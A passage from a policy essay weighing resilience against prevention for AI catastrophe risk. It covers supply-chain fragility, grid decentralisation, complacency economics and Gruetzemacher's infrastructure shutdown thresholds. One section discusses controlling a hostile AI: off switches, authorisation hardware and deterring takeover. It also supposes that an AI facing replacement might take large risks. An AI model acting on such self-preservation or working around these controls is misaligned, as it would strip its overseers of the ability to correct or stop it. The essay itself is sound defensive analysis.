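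DNA screening can also fail, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not check. It requires foresight, since companies must be able to recognise a dangerous sequence, so Wildavsky would have called it anticipation. He classified strategies by whether they take effect before or after the harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor care more about whether they take effect inside or outside the AI model. Wildavsky's general case against relying on prediction, if anything, counts slightly against DNA screening, so screening needs separate evidence to support it.

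### Normal accidents and competitive advantage

Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, bases his case for resilience more on accidents than on attacks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are. They are so complex that failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. For example, one fault starts a fire while another silences the fire alarm. These systems are also tightly coupled, which means that events move fast and operators can't isolate the part that has failed. A university is complex too, but mistakes there seldom spread because it has time and slack.

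AI agents are likely to make both problems worse. Companies are connecting them to systems that are already complex, and the agents act quickly and sometimes unpredictably. Jackson concludes that governments and companies should expect "normal AI accidents" and prepare for them. A company could limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, so that a mistake produces dozens of unwanted deliveries rather than thousands. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls that work without AI. Data centres could develop ways to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off the other customers.

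Perrow's theory also raises doubts about some resilience measures. He warned that an extra alarm or fire suppressor might allow new combinations of failures. Short adds that backups divide the risk only if they fail independently. The theory therefore supports spare capacity, slower processes and the ability to disconnect a faulty part more than another layer of automatic protection.

Jackson also argues that resilience gives countries and companies a competitive advantage. Long-run success depends on the benefit of AI minus the cost of its accidents, so a country that obtains advanced AI late but handles accidents better could overtake the leader. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower.

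How much this matters depends on how much damage accidents do. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year. The leader loses 98 a year to accidents, and a rival that starts five years later loses about 93. The rival's net gain is then 6.9 a year and the leader's is 2, so the rival catches up about seven years after the leader began. If the leader loses only 20 and the rival 19, their net gains are 80 and 81, and catching up takes about 400 years. Jackson therefore calls resilience less critical in scenarios where AI brings a net benefit.

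Companies may also be reluctant to pay for resilience. Jackson recalls scholars' concern after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a firm gains little from protecting itself if a careless partner can still pass on the damage. Competition alone is therefore unlikely to produce enough resilience, and Jackson suggests cooperation between firms or government leadership.

### Does the argument depend on AI staying normal?

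Much of the case so far is that prevention is costly, slow or incomplete. Those flaws are a reason to invest in resilience, but they don't show that resilience would be enough.

Some resilience measures, such as whistleblower protection and spare transformers for the power grid, are worth having in nearly any future. Kapoor and Narayanan also separate their argument about misuse from their forecast that AI will spread slowly through the economy, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, so fast progress would refute their argument only if attackers gained more from it.

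The claim that resilience should come first is weaker. Trial and error works only if people survive their errors and can learn from them. Most of these writers allow exceptions. Wildavsky would still guard against the most dangerous harms, and Marchant and Stevens would be more cautious about irreversible ones. Jackson sets extinction scenarios aside and writes that this "should not be read as an argument against prevention".

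Narayanan and Kapoor go further and regard hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity as the primary defence even against AI systems that act against their users' intentions. This follows from their view that people will stay in control and that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent. The AI Futures Project rejects that view. Narayanan and Kapoor have given no reason to think the same defences would hold if their view is wrong.

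Wildavsky accepted prevention where the danger is predictable and the remedy is known. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence meets both conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor think it meets neither, because they consider the danger speculative and the controls unenforceable. Someone who is unsure which side is right seems to face an unpredictable danger, for which Wildavsky recommended resilience. But he recommended it because people learn from their mistakes, and nobody would be left to learn if superintelligence caused human extinction.

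### Why governments neglect resilience

Even for recoverable disasters, resilience works only if someone builds it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor repeated a long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in areas such as pandemic prevention. Yet in slides about their essay, which the World Bank has published, Narayanan wrote that "we're on track" in society's readiness for catastrophic risks.

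Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried in their May 2026 essay. They write that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and hospitals, utilities and small local governments to strengthen their defences. They doubt the US federal government is good at organising this. Even on measures both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, they had yet to see concrete federal action. Restricting AI companies is more tempting because a president can do it alone and the companies bear most of the burden.

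This admission weakens part of their case. They reject nonproliferation partly because it would need unprecedented international coordination, but resilience needs extensive coordination within each country, and they doubt that the United States can manage it. A fair comparison would be between the nonproliferation and the resilience that governments are likely to deliver. One practical advantage of resilience is that even small efforts help. A hospital that tests its backup generator is safer even if no other hospital does, whereas a ban on dangerous models protects that hospital only if nearly every capable developer obeys it.

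## The case for cutting dependence on supply chains and central infrastructure

A tested generator makes one hospital safer, but the hospital still relies on the same grid, fuel depots and software as its neighbours. Some advocates of resilience therefore want to change these shared systems. They argue that attackers, accidents, wars and hostile AI all do much of their harm through the same few systems, so a government could reduce the harm from all of them by making those systems less concentrated, without knowing which threat is coming.

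The car industry offers two small examples. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim recounts that all the suppliers of metallic car paint bought their pigment from a single factory, which the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down. In November 2025, export controls on Nexperia chips from China disrupted the industry again, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. The causes were different, but a second, unrelated supplier would have limited the damage in both cases.

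A system is less concentrated when no single failure removes much of its total output. Suppose one power station serves a million people and has a 1% chance each year of a long breakdown. A hundred small stations, each just as likely to break down, could each serve a town of 10,000 people. Either way, an average of 10,000 people a year lose power. But with the small stations, roughly one town a year loses power and its neighbours can help, instead of all million people losing it about once a century. Dispersal makes the worst case smaller without making breakdowns rarer, and it works only if the small stations fail independently.

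### Smaller targets

The argument began with energy. In 1979 the Pentagon's civil defence agency commissioned a study of the American energy system, later published as *Brittle Power* (Lovins and Lovins, 1982). *Brittle Power* concluded that a few people could probably black out most of the United States, and that a small group could cut off three-quarters of the natural gas to the eastern states in one evening without leaving Louisiana. The system had become this vulnerable because engineers had connected power stations, pipelines and refineries one at a time without considering the effect on the whole.

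After the oil embargo of 1973, American politicians looked for substitutes for foreign oil, such as synthetic fuel and Arctic gas. Lovins and Lovins objected that these would be even easier to disrupt. They wanted protection against every kind of disruption, "accidental or deliberate, foreseen or unforeseen". They proposed using energy more efficiently and getting it from many small, varied sources. When fear of terrorism revived interest in their book, Lovins and Lovins (2001) complained in *Preface to the 2001 Edition of Brittle Power* that little had changed in 20 years.

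The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of normal accidents Jackson applies to AI, extended the argument beyond energy. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow observes that governments try to prevent disasters, limit the damage and respond afterwards, but usually leave the target unchanged. He would also make the target smaller. A 90-ton railway tank car of chlorine can endanger up to seven million people, whether a tornado, an industrial accident or a bomb breaks it open. Smaller loads would reduce the harm in all three cases. He writes that he would recommend the same changes even if terrorism disappeared.

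He admits that the size of a target hardly matters in an epidemic or a terrorist attack with biological or radiological weapons. This is a serious gap for AI risk, because a biological attack is a standard example of misuse. Smaller power stations would not slow a pathogen, although they might help hospitals stay open while it spread.

Perrow also disagrees with Lovins and Lovins about politics. Lovins and Lovins would leave the corporate economy as it is, because they expect buyers to choose small energy sources once governments stop favouring large ones. Perrow blames deregulation for much of the concentration of economic power, and he wants regulators to stop private companies from accumulating so much of it. For example, as American airlines became fewer in the 1990s, they routed more passengers through a few hubs, and a computer breakdown at one major airport can now paralyse air travel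 across sections of the country.

### Decentralisation as a defence against power

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, fears concentrated power for another reason. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. The idea is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to choose ones that don't hand more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin defends the combination by considering what would happen without each part:

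- **Without the focus on defence**, attackers keep the upper hand. Catastrophe is then a constant risk, and so is a strongman who offers protection and stays in power permanently.
- **Without decentralisation**, everyone depends on a centre that "is often itself the source of risk". Buterin's example is COVID-19, which government-funded research may have caused, and which the World Health Organization took years to accept was airborne.
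- **Without acceleration**, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the restrictions gets ahead.

In 2024 Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8% or 9%. But he also worried that people would respond to the danger by giving one organisation all the power, creating a world government that nobody could escape.

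Solar panels and batteries fit both of Buterin's principles. They can keep a house running through a blackout, and they would make it harder for a government to punish the owner by cutting off the electricity. His ideas also fill part of the gap that Perrow left. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which air filters already slow the virus indoors, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from openly published instructions. These measures would protect people even if the usual vaccine factories had closed.

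Some of Buterin's proposals change incentives. If an AI hacked equipment and used it to do catastrophic harm, he would hold the equipment's owners or operators liable. In the European blackout, the electricity companies would have to pay for the damage, which would give them a strong reason to fix their control software beforehand.

Buterin would accept some central control. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way to do this would be to use industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign a weekly authorisation, which would probably be easier while few firms make such chips. He regards both liability and the cut in computing power as stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

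Many technologies help both attackers and defenders, which is a difficulty for d/acc. An air filter is clearly defensive, but an AI model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever runs it first. Buterin's rule gives little guidance on such a model until someone works out which side would gain more.

### Fragility as its own route to catastrophe

Manheim argues that fragility is dangerous even without an attacker. He suggests that even the white and grey balls in Bostrom's urn (beneficial technologies and mixed ones) could eventually destroy civilisation, because each new technology depends on others. His fragile world hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

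The basic arithmetic is simple. If a system needs all of its *n* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

If each part has a 1% chance of failing, a system that needs all 10 of its parts fails about 10% of the time, and one that needs all 100 fails 63% of the time. Real systems do better when some parts can replace others. An old family farm needed a blacksmith and draft animals, but could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers to run its irrigation. If the servers fail, the neighbours probably lose them too, so the farm can't borrow from them.

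Manheim accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false. New technology must keep sacrificing resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications. Economic growth must not produce so much spare wealth that robustness becomes easy to afford. And weaknesses must remain hard to find, so that some failures come as a surprise.

For fragility to end in collapse, it must also be impossible to return to simpler methods, and failures must spread or share a cause. The least intuitive condition is that failures must be rare. Frequent small failures show engineers where a system is weak. If moderate spending on safety makes failures less frequent, people may keep adding dependencies, which makes the eventual failure larger. Wildavsky had a similar worry when he defended trial and error. For example, a grid operator that prevents every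 small blackout may have no staff who have restarted the grid.

AI could weaken Manheim's third assumption by helping engineers find hidden flaws cheaply. But it also adds dependencies. RUSI notes that organisations often buy AI products without being able to see the training data, models and hosting services behind them. Manheim calls the risk significant and growing but gives no probability for it. Computer networks are a partial counterexample to the idea that complexity automatically makes systems fragile, because engineers designed them to survive failures. But Manheim points out that designers prepare mainly for the faults they expect.

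### What the measures do and what they cost

**Spare capacity** lets one part take over from another. On American destroyers in the Second World War, any of the four boilers could drive any of the four engines. The extra pipes and valves cost money, but they let the ship keep moving after heavy damage. Small units are cheaper to duplicate than large ones. According to Lovins and Lovins, duplicating the small computers in one commercial system of the early 1980s added about 20% to the cost of the computer-room hardware, but only 5–10% to the total cost of computing. For an electricity company, spare capacity means buying transformers that may sit unused for years.

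**Diverse suppliers** protect a buyer when one supplier, or one type of product, fails. But the buyer may lose bulk discounts and have to test more products and stock more kinds of spare parts. Lovins and Lovins suggest standardising the connections between parts of a system while varying the parts themselves. For example, power stations could supply the same voltage while running on different fuels. Diverse backups can also fail in new ways. At a nuclear reactor in Colorado, an emergency system that dropped steel balls into the core went off by accident, and the operators reportedly spent most of a year vacuuming the balls out.

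**Stockpiles** give people time to respond when supplies are interrupted. Around 1980, Sweden required owners of new boilers to keep nine or ten months' supply of fuel. British carmakers kept so little steel that a rail strike could quickly stop production. Stocks tie up money and space, and some goods, such as medicines, expire. Using less is a cheaper way to gain time, since a building that needs half as much heat can last twice as long on the same tank. Lovins and Lovins put efficiency first for this reason. Efficiency also lowers fuel bills in years when nothing goes wrong.

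**Local production** shortens the route that an attacker or a storm can block. It usually loses economies of scale, and it may still depend on distant supplies. In early 1977, bottled gas spared rural New England the shortages that closed factories on the Midwest's pipeline network. But the gas came from distant fields, and in the Ohio River Valley, lorries couldn't always reach customers on snowbound roads. A better test of resilience than location is how long a source keeps working after deliveries stop. Imported solar panels do better on this test than a diesel generator, which needs regular fuel.

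**Islanding** means splitting a grid into areas that can supply themselves. Operators disconnect an area, match its demand to its own power stations (which may mean cutting off some users), and reconnect it when the wider grid is stable. During the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States, the city of Holyoke, Massachusetts, separated itself and ran on its own gas turbine. Lovins and Lovins report that the turbine paid for itself in those four hours. The Finnish city of Jyväskylä did the same during a general strike, and the savings from keeping its factories open reportedly covered the cost of its power station. These cases are unusually favourable. A town that bought a turbine and never had a blackout would have to justify the cost by the turbine's everyday use.

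Manual fallback lets people run essential equipment without the usual computers or power supply. The American Petroleum Institute published a guide to nine ways of pumping petrol during a power cut, including by bicycle and hand crank. The equipment is often cheap, but someone has to know how to use it. Manheim notes that businesses discard old equipment and lose techniques when older workers leave, so employers would have to pay for regular practice. That practice might also slow gradual disempowerment.

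### When the backups fail together

All of these measures lose much of their value if the backups share a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier has a 5% chance of failing for reasons of its own and a 1% chance of failing from a cause that would stop all its competitors too. Its total chance of failure is

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%, or about 6%.

A buyer with three such suppliers loses all of them if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not and all three happen to fail separately:

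0.01 + (0.99 × 0.05³) = 1.01%.

Almost all of that 1.01% comes from the shared cause. A buyer who assumed the three were independent would cube 5.95% and get 0.02%, which understates the risk nearly fiftyfold.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that all fail | Chance if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1.00% | Practically zero |

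A second supplier reduces the risk a lot, a third reduces it a little, and seven more barely change it. Making one of the three suppliers independent of the shared cause of failure would help much more. If that supplier switched to unrelated software and still failed 5.95% of the time, the chance of losing all three would fall to about 0.07%.

Suppliers that run the same software are therefore not independent. In the Shai-Hulud attack of 2025, hackers compromised a handful of widely used software packages, and routine updates carried the malicious code into other projects. The attack compromised up to 25,000 projects, according to RUSI. AI could make such attacks more likely. If the shared risk in the example rose from 1% to 5%, the chance of losing all three suppliers would also rise to 5%, and adding more suppliers that run the same software would not lower it.

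Shared weaknesses can be hard to see from a list of suppliers. Manheim cites research finding that 12–13% of the direct suppliers of consumer goods, healthcare and manufacturing firms depended on the same companies one step further back. Different products can also share a flaw. The Spectre vulnerabilities affected processors that used the same general technique to run faster, so buying from another manufacturer did not necessarily avoid them.

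### Efficiency and security

The main economic objection is that concentration lowers costs and often improves security. Decentralisation can also give attackers more ways in. Lovins and Lovins acknowledge this for telephone networks, where extra connections make it easier both to reroute calls and to break in. If each of the hundred small power stations were three times as likely to fail as the large one, an average of 30,000 people a year would lose power instead of 10,000, so someone concerned only with the average would keep the large station.

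One reply is that a large blackout is worse than many small ones that affect the same number of people in total. A town without power can borrow generators and engineers from the next town, but little outside help is available when a whole continent loses power. Paying more in ordinary years to avoid the largest losses can therefore make sense, as it does with insurance. How much more is worth paying depends on how likely those losses are and how well people would recover from them.

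Another reply is that a concentrated system may look efficient because its owners don't pay for all the damage it can cause. Manheim points out that the most a company can lose is its own existence. Suppose a grid company worth €1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout that costs society €20 billion. The blackout would bankrupt the company, so its expected loss is €10 million a year, compared with €200 million for society. The company would refuse to spend €50 million a year on preventing the blackout, even though society would gain. Resilience is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it and each company has a reason to leave the spending to others.

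Some advocates see little trade-off. Perrow writes that breaking up the concentrated power industry would "barely decrease efficiency". Lovins and Lovins argued in 1982 that small sources and efficiency were already the cheapest options. In Reason's *Fracturing the Soft-Tech Fix*, a reviewer objected that they presented one energy strategy as the single best for the nation, when markets should decide. This is only partly fair, since Lovins and Lovins expected their strategy to win in a free market. But if it was so cheap, it is surprising that they saw so little progress by 2001, which they blamed on policymakers. Manheim's account suggests that markets would have built too little resilience even without bad policy, in which case resilience needs regulation or public money.

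Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since 1982, so cost estimates from that year are a poor guide to what decentralised energy would cost now. The engineering advice in *Brittle Power* is less dated. Lovins and Lovins recommend connecting the parts of a system loosely, so that they share power in normal times and can separate when something fails. This keeps many of the savings from a large grid, and most of the additional cost comes from making the parts separable. An electricity company could still buy its cybersecurity from a specialist, as long as it kept the switches, spare parts and trained staff to run without that specialist.

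## The case that resilience makes prevention work

Prevention and resilience compete for money, but they could also help each other. Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with cars and petrol, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable, as with a car and a bus pass. A government can easily pursue both strategies, but it is harder to show that they are complements.

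In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues treat societal resilience as a further layer of defence in depth. They argue that safeguards on an AI model are not enough, because they may fail once people are using the model, and because some risks appear only when AI systems interact with one another or with institutions such as banks and hospitals, where no developer controls the result. If a model helps someone plan a biological attack despite its training to refuse, a DNA company may still reject the person's order for DNA, quarantines may slow the outbreak, and doctors may be able to treat the sick with stockpiled medicines.

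Bengio and colleagues are much less sure how well this layer works, and call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. Most of the evidence comes from disasters unrelated to AI, and some of it shows how one weak part of a system can limit the benefit of stronger parts. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

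Funding for resilience is also small compared with spending on AI. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic for work on AI's economic effects, and up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but for a range of causes that includes AI resilience. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. AI developers have little reason to close the gap, since they bear only part of the harm their products cause.

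Some resilience work could make prevention harder. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which finds unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one. Attackers could use a similar tool to find flaws to exploit.

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience can change what people are able to do about a dangerous AI system. It would have to do this to make the other layers of defense work better, because an extra layer otherwise helps only when the others fail.

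### Keeping recovery possible

Gruetzemacher starts from the definition of loss of control used by Bengio and colleagues, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and treats the two cases as separate problems. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the AI system, remove the threat and rebuild. If it would be impossible, no such plan can help, so the useful work has to be done earlier, to make regaining control possible, even if extremely costly.

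This calls for two kinds of resilience, which Gruetzemacher compares to a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling keeps the worst incidents small enough to recover from. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Large power stations and grids could keep a physical off switch that hacking alone cannot bypass, and restarting them could require more than one person to be present. Governments could also monitor genetic engineering equipment, which would help against terrorists too.

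The underlying idea, which Gruetzemacher takes from researchers at RAND, is that defenders may not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. Many advocates of prevention doubt that any barrier would hold such a system. Even if some barriers would, experts would still have to list every condition that keeps recovery possible and keep updating the list, and Gruetzemacher does not know which organisation could manage this. He also warns that measures designed to stop human attackers may be too weak.

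### Surviving the cure

The second kind of resilience deals with the harm that people do to themselves when they try to stop an AI system. Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** disrupts a single data centre at most.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for instance by closing cloud regions or disconnecting parts of the network.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity across a wide area. It would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

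A Class 2 shutdown would resemble the European blackout, except that governments would cause it on purpose and might have to prolong it. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and can be reset quickly, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against a hostile system, leaders would escalate in steps and keep each step in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. If they restored power too early, the threat could return.

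Leaders who expect a shutdown to cause mass hunger may put it off until it is too late. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes preparing societies to live through one. He thinks food is probably the easiest place to begin, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, including one that destroys infrastructure. He would then turn to supplies of medicine and backup power, and gas for cold countries in winter.

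He considers resilience more politically realistic than a pause in AI development. This is plausible for food stockpiles, which threaten nobody's business. But he also writes that no state has acted on the research about food, so a lack of opposition has not been enough. Compulsory hardware checks in every robot would be harder still, because manufacturers would have to redesign their products and most countries would have to agree.

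### When to order a shutdown

Gruetzemacher suggests that leaders should shut down infrastructure once the damage from an incident would be roughly as large as the damage from the shutdown. Leaders would have to decide before they knew how much damage was coming, so the rule must also account for how likely that damage is.

Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and averts a loss *L*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Waiting then costs *p* × *L* on average. Leaders should act once this is greater than *C*, which means once

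*p* > *C*/*L*.

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, the threshold is 20%. If food stores and backup power reduce *C* to 5, the threshold falls to 5%. Suppose experts put the probability at 10%, so that the expected loss from waiting is 10. An unprepared government should wait, because a shutdown would cause a loss of 20, but a prepared government should act, because its loss from a shutdown would be only 5.

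The result changes with the assumptions, as these illustrative cases show.

| Case | *C* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Prepared | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Prepared, but shutdowns work only half the time | 5 | 100 | 10% |
| Preparation also halves the loss from the incident | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Unprepared, with a far larger loss | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

In the third case, a shutdown averts only half the loss on average, so leaders need twice as high a probability to justify it. In the fourth case, food stores also help people survive the incident itself, which makes waiting less dangerous and cancels part of the stores' effect on the threshold.

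The last case is closer to an existential catastrophe. The threshold is so low that a leader who believed the numbers would act on almost any serious warning, even without food stores. Preparation could still matter because leaders may doubt the numbers, or may weigh deaths they would certainly cause more heavily than deaths they might prevent.

The same reasoning applies before an AI system has harmed anyone. Suppose a regulator discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that thousands of hospitals and power companies use. If they can't operate without the model, withdrawing it would be a disaster, so the regulator may leave it running. The regulator can withdraw it with little disruption if they have kept manual controls and a second supplier. In this case resilience makes prevention easier, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to contain a superintelligence.

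Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience would deter a hostile AI. A system considering a takeover would have fewer reliable ways to win, and people could more credibly threaten to shut down the infrastructure it needed if they could survive the shutdown themselves. He offers no experiment to support the claim, which depends on the AI weighing its chances and preferring to do nothing rather than fail. He acknowledges that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks. Deterrence also wouldn't prevent accidents, since they aren't deliberate.

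### False alarms and abuse

A lower threshold means more shutdowns, and most of the additional ones will be mistakes. Suppose governments worldwide face 50 alarms over several decades. Ten each have a 30% chance of being real, and the other 40 each have a 10% chance. A real threat does 100 units of harm if nobody acts.

| | Unprepared (*C* = 20) | Prepared (*C* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that lead to a shutdown | 10 | 50 |
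| Real threats stopped | 3 | 7 |
| Unnecessary shutdowns | 7 | 43 |
| Real threats missed | 4 | 0 |
| Total cost | 600 | 250 |

Preparation cuts the total loss by more than half, but unnecessary shutdowns rise from 7 to 43. After a few of these, people might ignore the next shutdown order, and governments might not refill the food stores in time. If the loss from a shutdown rose above 10, acting on the weaker alarms would no longer be worthwhile.

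Safety systems can also cause damage by malfunctioning. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Gruetzemacher rejects automatic triggers for Class 2 shutdowns in all but extreme circumstances because a false alarm would be so harmful. He wants leaders to have extremely high confidence that the threat is real before a shutdown, though he doubts they could reach it quickly.

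This requirement is hard to reconcile with his argument for preparation. If leaders must be almost certain in every case, making shutdowns less disruptive won't lead them to act much sooner. If they may act on a 5% chance, they will usually be responding to a false alarm. Better detection would ease the conflict, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework.

Governments could also misuse the power to shut things down. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during the protests of January 2011. The economic damage from such an order is one deterrent, and resilience would weaken it by reducing the damage. A legislature could make every shutdown order expire after a few days unless it voted to renew it, much as Marchant and Stevens recommend for laws on new technology. But an automatic expiry could restore power to a hostile system before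 anyone had removed it. Requiring a court's approval beforehand would avoid that problem but would slow the response.

### Whether preparation breeds complacency

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks. Some drivers whose cars have anti-lock brakes, for example, follow the car in front more closely. The added risk usually cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit, but it can occasionally outweigh it. Critics of resilience could similarly fear that a government with full food stores and a well-rehearsed shutdown plan might allow companies to release AI systems that it would otherwise have stopped.

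In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection from self-insurance. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss but, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains, not its size. Self-insurance lowers the size of the loss. A burglar alarm is self-protection because it makes a break-in less likely, and a safe is self-insurance because it limits what a burglar can take. Prevention is mostly self-protection and resilience is mostly self-insurance, although some resilience measures, such as login checks, also make a loss less likely.

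Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% probability and would cause a loss of 100. Prevention costs 3 and halves the probability. Resilience costs 2 and halves the loss.

| Policy | Expected loss | Spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prevention only | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Resilience only | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Both | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Prevention reduces the expected loss by 5 on its own, but by only 2.5 once the government has paid for resilience. That is less than prevention costs, so the government would be right to skip it. Resilience can therefore reduce spending on prevention even if nobody becomes careless. *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, a working paper, finds similar substitution when people use several methods at once to guard against a loss of income. Defence in depth has this property too, because a stronger layer leaves fewer threats for the other layers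 to stop.

The answer changes if resilience lowers the cost of prevention, as it did for the regulator withdrawing a flawed model. If that cost falls from 3 to 2, doing both costs 6.5 and becomes the best policy. The answer also changes if resilience cannot reduce the loss. Food stores don't help against extinction, so prevention would still be worth 5 and a government would be wrong to skip it. The complacency objection is most serious when officials prepare for a recoverable disaster and then assume they are also safe from an irreversible one.

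### Separate budgets

In *National Adversity* (2008), the economists Toshihiro Ihori and Martin McGuire describe another way for resilience to crowd out prevention. They imagine an island that floods every other year without dikes and every sixth year with dikes six feet tall. The island can also store goods in dry years to use in flood years.

Suppose each flood destroys goods worth 120. Without dikes, the islanders can store 60 in each dry year and use it in the flood year that follows, which leaves them 60 worse off every year than if floods never happened. With dikes, they can store 20 in each of five dry years and use the 100 when the flood comes in the sixth, which leaves them only 20 worse off every year. The dikes are therefore worth 40 a year, before subtracting the cost of building them.

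An agency responsible only for dikes could easily miss this. Once the stores exist, a flood year is no worse than a dry year, so making floods rarer seems pointless. The benefit of the dikes appears in another agency's budget, as a smaller bill for stored goods. In the simplest version of their model, Ihori and McGuire find that governments that fail to coordinate stores and dikes would spend nothing on prevention. They call this self-inflicted moral hazard. Moral hazard normally means taking more risk because someone else will pay for the damage, but here the country pays for everything itself. A later version, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, attributes the problem to short-sighted bureaucracies.

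This result is theoretical, and its simplest version assumes that the country can insure itself fully at a fair price, which no country can do against a global catastrophe. But the problem of separate budgets is realistic. An AI regulator and a civil defence agency would probably answer to different ministers, and neither would get credit for saving the other money. Ihori and McGuire want governments to coordinate the two much more closely. A treasury could, for example, ask both agencies to estimate how each proposal would change the other's costs.

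### Evidence from climate policy

Climate policy has a similar split between mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (coping with the warming that occurs). Researchers have worried that fallback technologies for cooling the planet or removing carbon dioxide from the air would weaken support for cutting emissions.

Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested on about 340,000 people on Facebook whether information about geoengineering changed their willingness to support a large American environmental organisation. They found little to no sign that people became less willing because a fallback might exist, or more willing because they were alarmed that scientists were considering one.

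The experiment is weak evidence about AI, although it was large and measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. The participants were members of the public responding to information online, while the complacency objection is mainly about officials and companies with money at stake. Reading about a possible technology is also different from living in a country that has already paid for one. The result counts against the idea that merely discussing resilience undermines prevention, but it is not much evidence about how governments divide their budgets.

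Work on climate budgets supports Ihori and McGuire's call for coordination. Kane and Shogren's *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy* (2000) argues that adaptation changes both the costs and the benefits of cutting emissions, and that policymakers often neglect this obvious point. *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*, from the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, adds that studying adaptation and mitigation separately can bias the estimated cost of each. Policy may then cost more than necessary without reducing the risk further.

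Adaptation might encourage prevention if the people who cause the risk have to pay for adaptation. Doncaster, Tavoni and Dyke (2017), in *Using adaptation insurance to incentivize climate-change mitigation*, point out that if every possible future is costly, cutting emissions becomes a necessary investment rather than an altruistic sacrifice. They propose using adaptation insurance to encourage those cuts.

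A government could try something similar with AI by charging developers for food stores and backup power, and charging less for systems that pose less risk. Developers would then save money by making their systems safer. If taxpayers paid the full cost, developers would not have this incentive, and the complacency objection would be harder to answer. The charge would work only if officials could tell which systems were safer, which would take the same testing that prevention needs.

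## What makes a strategy robust under uncertainty

The calculations so far have used invented probabilities. A treasury choosing between a new AI regulator and a national food store would need real ones, and nobody can supply them with much confidence. In the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely each outcome is, or how to value the outcomes. The dispute about AI involves all three.

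A common recommendation for such cases is a robust strategy, meaning one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, including those in which its assumptions are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's test for policies is an informal version of this standard. But "acceptably well" can be defined in several ways, which can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Four ways to choose

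Suppose a government can spend mainly on prevention, spend mainly on resilience, or split the money. The table gives invented losses out of 100 for four possible futures.

| Strategy | No catastrophe | Infrastructure collapse | Engineered pandemic | Hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Resilience | 4 | 15 | 25 | 95 |
| Mixed | 9 | 30 | 28 | 55 |

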